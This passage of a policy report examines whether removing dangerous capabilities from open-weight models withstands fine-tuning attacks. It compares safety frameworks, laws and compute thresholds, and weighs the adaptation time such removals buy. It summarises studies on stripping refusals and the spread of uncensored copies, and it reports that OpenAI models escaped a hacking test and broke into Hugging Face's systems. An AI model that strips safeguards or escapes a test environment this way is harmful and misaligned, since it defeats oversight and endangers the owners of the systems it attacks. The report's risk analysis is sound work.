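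The gap grows with model size because larger models contain more knowledge. Accuracy rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to about 85 percent in the largest. If both went from 5 to 95 percent compliance, the gap would be about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. These figures understate the difference, because guessing gives 25 percent on the benchmark, which puts the large model 60 points above guessing and the small one only 30.

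With their safeguards in place, most of the models had about the same low E, regardless of size. A developer that tests only the version it intends to publish could therefore conclude that a much more capable model is no more dangerous than a small one. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published tests of their models with the safeguards removed.

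The measure is crude because it multiplies willingness to answer dangerous questions (r) by accuracy on harmless ones (a), so it will be too high for a model that knows the textbook facts but can't help with the real task. The study covered only Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the gap also widened with size. Its formula still helps separate two kinds of safeguard. Refusal training acts on r, which an attacker can restore at almost no cost. Filtering and unlearning act on a, and only they could narrow the gap by making the stripped model less capable.

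In August 2026, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues) made a larger comparison of how reliably attackers can restore r. It tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and keeping the most harmful result.

A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because careless fine-tuning can produce a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Without this condition, one attack cut a Qwen model's general score from 59 to 18 percent.

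Every model failed against at least one attack. The harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, measures how compliant, specific and convincing the harmful answers were, and each model's worst result was above 0.74. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The TAR method, which rehearses attacks during training, lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12. But the TAR model's score for general ability was only about 0.18 before any attack, against 0.45 for the ordinary model. Early checks gave no reason to expect larger models to resist better. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples.

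Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. One of them cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full attack. It could still protect a business from accidentally damaging its model's safeguards.

Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models could be made to stop refusing requests. Their result applies directly to any safeguard that relies on refusal, which probably includes at least part of Meta's extra training. It doesn't show whether an attacker could restore what Moonshot filtered out.

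### Modified copies in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These tags mark models whose safeguards someone has removed. The count doesn't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them, and it may include several copies of the same model.

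Some of the models that uploaders have modified are recent and strong. By 11 November, within about a week of the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, one uploader was advertising an "unrestricted" version. The change probably adds little for hacking, since K3.1 Pro already refused none of AISI's tasks, but it could matter more for other subjects. Uploaders have also modified GLM-5.3, which exploited known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts in Anthropic's tests. In separate Anthropic tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

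Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but saw a clear difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone. I think Woodward has the stronger argument, because people who use a ready-made copy don't need the money or skill to remove refusals themselves.

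In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled as made for offensive hacking. Other modified models by the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3. Someone who restored the training that Moonshot left out of K3.1 Pro could probably share the result on the same site if they gave it a less provocative name.

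## How frontier safety frameworks depend on removal lasting

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, these frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Under most frameworks, the developer evaluates a model, compares the results with a capability threshold, applies the safeguards for that level, and then decides whether to release the model. If removing a capability brings the model below the threshold, both the choice of safeguards and the release decision depend on the removal lasting.

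### Where removal enters the verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. Above the High threshold for biology or cyber, OpenAI may not release a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Above the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

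Refusal training and capability removal have different effects under these rules. OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so refusal training can't bring a model below a threshold. Refusal training counts as a safeguard, and OpenAI has to explain how well it works in a Safeguards Report. Filtering and unlearning lower the capability score. If the score is low enough, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, and nobody has to report how well the removal would withstand an attack.

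This matters for closed models too, because the threshold also determines how carefully OpenAI has to guard the weights. A removal that brings a model below High lowers the required security standard. The weights may then be easier to steal, and a thief can try to undo the removal.

A developer could avoid this gap by treating removal as a safeguard. A sample framework by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists training data filtering as a safety mitigation, along with measures such as giving users access in stages. In a marked-up version, METR has developers compare risk with set tiers and then judge how effective the mitigations are. The developer would then need separate evidence that a filter works. It could report the model's score with and without the removal, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and estimate what it would cost to restore the capability.

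A verdict on one model can also carry over to later models. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one rated below High, unless it has reason to think capability has risen significantly. This is sensible when an update changes capability only slightly, but a developer needs new tests to know that, as Kimi K3's rapid gains in hacking showed.

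A company can correct a wrong verdict about a model it hosts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI then extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. If the weights had already been public, OpenAI could have published the same conclusion but could not have monitored or paused anyone else's copy.

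### Testing the model an attacker could build

A test for durability has to measure what the model can do after someone has tried to restore the removed capability. OpenAI's framework comes close to requiring this. Evaluators should approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, for example by fine-tuning it before its weights are released. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss. But the framework doesn't specify how many resources the simulated attack should use, and it doesn't require testers to train the model on material that was filtered out of its training data.

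According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an early version suggested using 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. An attack using 1 percent of the training computation would be about 18 times as large as the nine-hour attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, and more demanding than most published tests of tamper resistance.

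In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, because specific methods went out of date. Under the 2026 policy, which is looser still, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and describes its tests in Risk Reports published every three to six months.

Among the legal texts, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on durability. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, and for safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks. The Code does not set a number of fine-tuning steps or a cost that a safeguard must withstand, so each signatory has to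 justify its own standard.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they assess dangerous capabilities, but it does not prescribe a particular test. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls for testing models with scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps) and other augmentations. A filtered model could pass such a test and still be cheap to retrain.

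Casper and colleagues consider tampering tests necessary for judging the real risks of open-weight models. They also point out that developers often don't say in their model documentation how much data they filtered. Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell whether a low score reflects thorough removal or a weak model.

### When the weights leave the company

For an attacker, a stolen model and a published one are much the same, but they trigger different duties.

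OpenAI's framework treats the release of weights as a change in deployment that calls for a new review if the existing reports no longer apply. The framework gives three kinds of argument that a model is safe from malicious users: they can't get dangerous help from it, monitoring will catch them, or only trusted people have access. Only the first is available once the weights are public. OpenAI's example is a model that refuses and resists attempts to talk it out of refusing. For an open model, the argument would also have to show that users can't get the help by fine-tuning, and the evidence on refusal training suggests this is unlikely to succeed unless the model lacks the capability.

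Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and its policy covers theft but has no clause on open release. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely, if their models could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, the argument should also hold against well-resourced groups using "stolen or modified model weights".

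Anthropic makes these recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them on its own. They would be very demanding for an open release. A company that keeps its weights private can meet them largely by preventing theft, but a company that publishes its weights would have to show that people with millions of dollars couldn't restore the removed capability, or that the restored model wouldn't help them enough to matter.

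In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of insiders its security had to stop. It reasoned that its main biological threat involved many people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft was. This reasoning holds if a thief keeps the weights secret, but one theft can supply many people if the thief shares them, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

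Google DeepMind's framework explicitly justifies strong security against theft on the ground that a release of the weights may let anyone remove the safeguards and gain access to the dangerous capability. The same is true when the developer releases the weights itself.

The EU Code's security commitment runs until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. It also exempts models less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, an exemption that METR repeats in its sample framework. Guarding a weaker model may be pointless when anyone can download a stronger one, but only if that model is stronger in the dangerous capability itself. An open model that is stronger overall may still contain less virology knowledge than the closed model it exempts.

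Publishing the weights of the most capable models doesn't exempt developers from their other duties. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but not if it classifies them as posing systemic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to report any theft of weights that leads to death or injury. It doesn't ban open releases or require a separate license for them.

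### Attacks that improve after the verdict

OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do, and says it watches for better techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. After a reassessment, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. It can't change copies of published weights that people have already downloaded, though it can warn people and use the findings in its next release.

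Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective computation between the models the company had tested and a dangerous capability, to allow for future progress. If training costs fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, the rate estimated earlier for hardware and methods together, a sixfold margin would last about 15 months. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reported that one set of evaluations had not been designed to establish the buffer, because existing techniques couldn't give confident predictions, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal at the time but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

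The same update asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance. The current policy relies more on repeated Risk Reports, each of which covers every model Anthropic has publicly deployed and the company's plans for monitoring the risks. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches one. Both methods suit a company that can still act on later results.

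The provision best suited to weights that nobody can recall is in the EU Code, which requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that people circumvent. A regulator could reasonably ask how large this margin is for an open model and how long it will last. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but a review cannot change a model they have already published.

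### When a rival releases something similar

A removal stops protecting anyone once an equally capable model without it is available. Frameworks differ over what a developer may do then.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but several developers in turn could each be slightly more protective than the one before and still end up with very weak safeguards.

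The clause also doesn't distinguish between a rival's open model and a hosted one. If the company behind a hosted model soon repairs its safeguards, a developer that published weights in response will have caused a lasting increase in risk. So only another open release should count as matching an open release, and only after someone has compared the two on the dangerous capability.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to everyone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It is now allowed to justify going ahead partly by the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it does, it must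 publish its comparison with competitors and explain what it did to promote regulation. If the argument is a major part of its justification, its board and an independent trust must approve the Risk Report.

However, Anthropic has also committed to delaying development as needed if it has a clear lead in models that can automate AI research, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such arguments, it has committed to matching them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of safeguards depends partly on whether others adopt similar ones.

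Meta's framework, as first published in February 2025, includes the comparison with other models in its threshold. Its most severe category covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If that wording is read literally, a model can leave the category without any change to its weights if another company releases an equally capable model.

Fixed baselines keep a rival's release from changing whether a model counts as dangerous, though the release may change the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic apply. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 has a similar provision, which excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model.

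The table summarises how five of these texts deal with the points that matter most for a removal.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing after an attacker's fine-tuning | Yes, as an example for open weights | No fixed rule | Scaffolding and other augmentations | Fine-tuning among the methods; no set budget | Developer chooses |
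| Open release | Can trigger a new review | No clause | Warns that released weights can lose safeguards | Safety duties stay, security duty ends | No separate licence |
| Later improvements | Reassesses as needed | Risk Reports every 3–6 months | Early alert thresholds | Safety margin | Yearly review of the framework |
| Similar release by a rival | Weaker safeguards, on conditions | Extra analysis and approval | Adoption may depend on others | Security exemption if a better open model exists | Another AI model's output doesn't count as a public source |
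| Weight theft | Security tied to thresholds | Part of the safety argument | Security tied to thresholds | Security duty until publication | Practices for unreleased weights; some thefts reportable |

### Why compute thresholds cover less over time

Whether the legal duties apply depends partly on how much computation went into training the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies above 10²⁶, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $19 million and 10²⁶ about $190 million.

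Regulators like these thresholds because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But the number says less each year about what a model can do. If training methods improve by a factor of a each year, a capability that takes K operations today will take K/aᵗ after t years. It drops below a threshold of H operations after

t = ln(K/H) / ln(a) years.

Only better training methods affect the result of this formula. Cheaper chips let more developers train models above the threshold, but they don't change how much a model learns from each operation. So the law may cover more models every year and still miss a growing share of those with a given dangerous capability.

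The table applies the formula to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. It also shows the threshold the EU would need in three years to cover a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today. The yearly factors are the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Years until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ | Equivalent of today's 10²⁵ in three years |
|---|---|---|
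| 1.57 | 5.1 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10²² |

Lowering the threshold that far would cover many harmless models. The last figure in the table would cover even the *Deep Ignorance* models, which took about 2.3 × 10²² operations each. Some dangerous models may never have been near the threshold. A specialised biology model that took as little computation as AlphaFold, a hundred-thousandth of the EU figure, would be below the computation thresholds in both laws.

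The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation. Restoring a removed capability takes far less, and the nine-hour attack used only about one six-hundredth of that threshold. Someone could therefore undo a filter and publish the resulting model without taking on the original developer's duties, although other laws might still apply.

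The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new act of parliament. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. Designation is probably the better tool for a small model with a specific danger, but the model's weights may already be public by the time somebody notices it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

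A fixed threshold is still useful for identifying the developers most likely to reach a new capability first. Evaluations can then show whether their models are dangerous. The threshold is much less useful for finding the cheap copies that come later, when it matters most whether a removal lasts.

### Judging release day or the model's life

Developers can reasonably argue that a framework should judge only the risk a release adds when it happens. Nobody can forecast attack costs well. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, and Anthropic struggled even with a sixfold buffer. Falling training costs will also put many capabilities within reach whether or not a particular company publishes its model, so it seems unfair to blame that company for everything its model makes possible five years later. Under a strict forecast, developers might have to withhold models that researchers and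 defenders could use now, because of a risk that would have arisen anyway.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that nobody can undo an open release. The definition of successful removal given at the start required the score to stay at or below τ after any attack that a budget of B can buy. Adding time gives

max M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ, over all a in A(B, t), all formats f, and all t from 0 to L.

A(B, t) is the set of attacks that someone with B dollars can carry out t years after release, and L is how long the protection has to last. A test on release day checks only t = 0. The set mostly grows, because researchers publish better attacks and computation gets cheaper, so a model can satisfy the condition on release day and violate it a year later even though its original weights haven't changed.

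The two positions are closer than they look, because added risk also changes over time. Let T_U be the date when undoing the removal becomes affordable, and T_O the date when the attacker can afford some other route, such as another open model or training from scratch. The release gives the attacker an extra opportunity for

W = max(0, T_O − T_U) years.

In the earlier example, the attacker with $10,000 can afford to train from scratch after 5.0 years and to undo the safeguard after 5.7, so W is zero. The release gives the attacker nothing that cheaper training wouldn't provide sooner. If undoing the safeguard cost only $200 on release day, W would be the full five years, and a judgment of added risk based only on release day would not show how long the advantage lasts.

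So even a developer who accepts responsibility only for added risk has to estimate when the removal will stop working and when the attacker will have another way to get the capability. The removal only has to last until that second date, which is much more achievable than making it last forever.

For hacking, that may take only months, given how closely open models have followed closed ones. But a few months of unrestricted access to a new hacking capability could do a lot of damage, especially before defenders have fixed the flaws it can find.

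Counting releases that rivals are expected to make can also make those releases more likely. If every developer expects a rival to publish soon, each can conclude that its own release adds little and go ahead. The warning by Wallace and colleagues about many small increases applies here too. A framework can limit this by counting only models that are already available, and by treating predictions about rivals as one scenario instead of the expected case. The from-scratch cost is a safer basis for T_O because it depends less on what any one company decides.

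### What a recovery-cost forecast would contain

A developer could add a forecast of how long a removal will last to the reports it already writes. The forecast would start by describing the attacker. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons offers a useful model, a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Even if the attacker had only $1 million, a removal would have to cost $74 million to undo today to last three years, assuming costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year. No published removal method has been shown to cost nearly that much to undo.

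The example below uses a smaller attacker and invented figures for a model with no open-weight equal.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Highest tolerated score on a private biology test | 30% |
| Score with and without the removal | 27% and 65% |
| Attacker | $100,000, experienced engineers, published papers |
| Cheapest successful recovery, including data and failed runs | $2 million |
| Yearly fall in that cost | Factor of 2.2 |
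| Allowance for a better attack | Factor of 10 |
| Cheapest other route | $20 million, from scratch |
| Yearly fall in that cost | Factor of 4.2 |
| Removal becomes affordable to undo | After 3.8 years, or 0.9 with the better attack |
| Other route becomes affordable | After 3.7 years |

If nobody finds a better attack, the removal lasts until slightly after the attacker can afford to train a model from scratch. If someone finds an attack that is ten times cheaper straight after release, the attacker can use the model for about 2.8 years before being able to afford to train a new one. The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely the better attack is. Rosati and colleagues found an elevenfold saving from rebalancing the weights of a very small model, which suggests that allowing for a factor of 10 is not excessive.

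The cheapest successful recovery is the least reliable entry, because a better attack may exist. The forecast should therefore state who attacked the model, how much they spent, and whether they had the removed data. It should also cover attackers who put documents in the prompt.

A developer also needs to say in advance what it will do if the forecast proves wrong. It can restore safeguards on a hosted model or limit access to it. For an open model, it can warn governments and the public, support efforts to adapt, and withhold a successor that would make the problem worse. It could also agree to reassess all its similar models if, for example, an outside team restores the capability for less than a quarter of the forecast cost.

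A detailed account of a successful attack could help the people the removal is meant to stop. The developer could instead publish the attack's cost and result and show the method only to independent testers, much as Anthropic plans to show external reviewers material that it leaves out of its public Risk Reports. Outsiders would then have a dated prediction to check against later attacks. If a developer's removals kept failing earlier than predicted, it would find it harder to use the next one to justify a release.

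## What can be done with the time that removal buys

If removal only delays access to a dangerous capability, the value of removal depends on what people do in the meantime. A two-year delay achieves little if nobody prepares, but a hospital could benefit a great deal from six months spent repairing its software.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of dealing with a risky capability. "Capability-modifying" measures, such as unlearning and limits on release, change which AI systems exist or who can use them. Adaptation is meant to reduce the harm the capability does, on the assumption that it will spread.

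"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and applies these to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack essential services. Avoidance discourages the attempt, for example through international agreements to track down and prosecute attackers. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and patch software flaws before attackers exploit them. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the electricity grid. These measures work equally well whether the attackers retrained a filtered model, stole an unfiltered one or trained their own.

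Bernardi and colleagues expect capabilities to become harder to control as training gets cheaper and the number of developers grows. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. Keeping a fixed level of capability out of circulation would mean supervising smaller and smaller organisations, and perhaps one day individuals. Some developers will leave out safeguards to make a better product, and some governments will let them. The French company Mistral, for example, released some weights without safeguards so that users could develop their own. Controls also block good uses, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to people fighting disease.

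The paper treated unlearning as a safeguard that is harder to undo. Experiments published later in 2024 showed that attackers could easily reverse it, which strengthens the case for adaptation.

Adaptation has its own problems. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and AI is changing much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current adaptation efforts uneven and largely untested. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that preparation has to reinforce the governance of AI models, not replace it. Both removal and adaptation are therefore needed, because adaptation takes time and removal can provide some of it.

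### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time between frontier models gaining a capability and widely available models gaining it an "adaptation buffer". During this buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

Toner was answering a proposal to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. A policy aimed at the frontier only has to cover the few largest training runs, but the ability to help a novice make a weapon is a fixed level of capability, which more people can afford to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's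 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium; AI has no equally lasting bottleneck.

In symbols, a defence is ready in time if

T_f + s + D ≤ T_w.

T_f is the date when experts can clearly foresee the capability, and T_w is the date when it becomes widely available. s is how long people wait after T_f before they start work, and D is how long the work takes.

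Toner suggests lengthening the buffer from both ends. Better forecasts and tests make T_f earlier, and temporary limits on access, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, make T_w later. Removing a capability from an open model also makes T_w later. But if the removal makes the danger seem distant and people start preparing a year later, s grows by a year, which cancels out a year of the delay in T_w.

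Toner doesn't promise that this will work. The buffer may be too short, several threats may arrive at once, or a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### How long it takes to repair software

By convention, people who find a software flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by the company's Mythos Preview model take two weeks to patch on average.

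The patch then has to reach the people who need it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* puts the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities at 43 days, up from 32. A separate analysis by Moody's found a median of 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Attackers are much quicker. Aspen Digital cites an average of less than a day between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Keeping a flaw quiet may also help less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

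A delay of three or four months would usually be enough to write a patch for a single flaw and for many organisations to install it. But AI finds so many flaws at once that patching them all in that time would be difficult.

Project Glasswing is the best evidence so far of how well defenders use a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within six to 12 months, according to SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. On 5 November, seven months after the project began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which later matched a June model from Anthropic on three simulated networks.

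By then Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the company's figures against a critical analysis by the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the findings to 680 projects, and their maintainers had released fixes for 629. VulnCheck's much-quoted figure of 217 counts only findings that Anthropic's public register marks as "fixed". At about 90 fixes a month, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take roughly four years. This estimate is rough because many reports are recent and maintainers will decide not to fix some of the problems.

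Checking and repairing flaws still takes people, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that agreed to receive them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

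Organisations that repair their own code have done better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Cornelißen notes that the public figures leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so the project has achieved more than the 629 fixes suggest.

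For open-source software, extra staff may therefore help more than extra delay. At the current pace, six more months would bring about 540 more fixes. Doubling the pace from the start would have brought 629 more in the same seven months.

### How long it takes to prepare for a biological attack

For biology, Toner lists broad-spectrum antivirals, vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiles of protective equipment, better detection of outbreaks and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Toner gives no timetable and presents the list as a sketch by a non-expert.

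The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Defenders also can't make a vaccine for a pathogen before they know what it is, so they would have to use the buffer for general preparations, such as factories that can switch quickly to a new product and laboratories that detect unusual infections early. A delay of four to seven months, the usual lead of closed models over open ones, would leave little time to build either.

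Screening DNA orders requires less construction, and a DNA supplier could start on its own. But an attacker can order from a supplier that doesn't screen, so screening can't be relied on until the last important supplier does it too.

Toner thought the buffer for one biological threat had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. Any delay that removal adds now would therefore extend a buffer that has already partly passed.

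### The case for keeping dangerous weights closed

The slow repairs under Glasswing support the view that the most dangerous weights should stay private. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while maintainers were still working through the first reports. In May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It warned that releasing a model without those safeguards would soon make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software.

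A closed model also lets a developer help defenders first. The think tank CEPS (2026) says the lag between closed and open models could give defenders time, but sees a problem in "who counts as a defender". A programme for vetted defenders naturally starts with large technology companies, but at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-assisted hacking, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

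*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that closed models are not far enough ahead of open ones to protect everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expects that by the time an open model can help terrorists build a biological weapon, far stronger closed systems will detect or contain the attack. The essay responds that this would require global surveillance, which no country could set up alone and many people would reject. It adds that models already show signs of helping with biological weapons, while the superhuman systems that would defend against them don't exist yet. Its author values open models and doesn't support regulating them today, but says there is no plan for defending against the worst risks they bring.

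Staged release is a compromise between publishing weights immediately and never publishing them. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Z.AI co-wrote that account. The stages gave some defenders early access, but the weights still became public, and by early October someone had uploaded a version made for offensive hacking.

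*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) suggests that developers might give some future weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would let a hospital or laboratory run a model on its own computers. But it would work only as long as every recipient kept the weights secure, and Meta's first Llama weights leaked after being shared under a similar arrangement. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper) describes a way to reduce that risk, in which the developer publishes most of a model's layers and runs the rest on its own servers. A leaked copy would be incomplete, and the developer could cut off a user's access. Casper considers it an open problem to make such a system secure, efficient and competitive.

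### The case for open release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Aspen Digital recounts that when Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own machines. An attacker can plan around a refusal, but a defender may have no time to apply for special access during an incident.

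Aspen Digital argues that restrictions become less effective as open models catch up, and that governments should instead give defenders tools, training and help checking results. Defenders have lawful access to their own systems, plenty of computing power and far more people than attackers do, but these advantages help only if defenders have capable models and know how to use them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise predicts that security will depend more on hardening the systems that use AI than on keeping computing power from adversaries.

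Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week of the Mythos announcement, also argues that if one country bans open models, another will build the best ones and gain the influence that comes with them. It adds that leaving a single private company to judge the security of the world's infrastructure is untenable, and that open models of similar strength would let outsiders check the company's claims. It notes that people predicted disaster from GPT-2 and GPT-4 too, but accepts that hacking may be a real red line.

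Some of its reassurances now look too optimistic. It called a delay of six to 18 months between closed and open models "a good balance", but recent delays have mostly been six months or less. It also predicted that hardware costs would limit misuse, estimating that a model of Mythos's size would need about 100 H100s and $10,000 a day. K3.1 Pro needs much less hardware, and its successful attacks on AISI's simulated networks cost about $42 each. Someone who rents the model from a hosting company pays only for what they use, though the company could refuse or monitor them.

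The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that defenders need open models, but not that they need the most dangerous ones immediately. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by several months but was still useful. It would have been just as useful for this purpose if its developer had filtered out everything about pathogens.

### What the disagreement depends on

Much of the dispute is about whether more access speeds up defence as much as attack, and the answer differs between hacking and biology.

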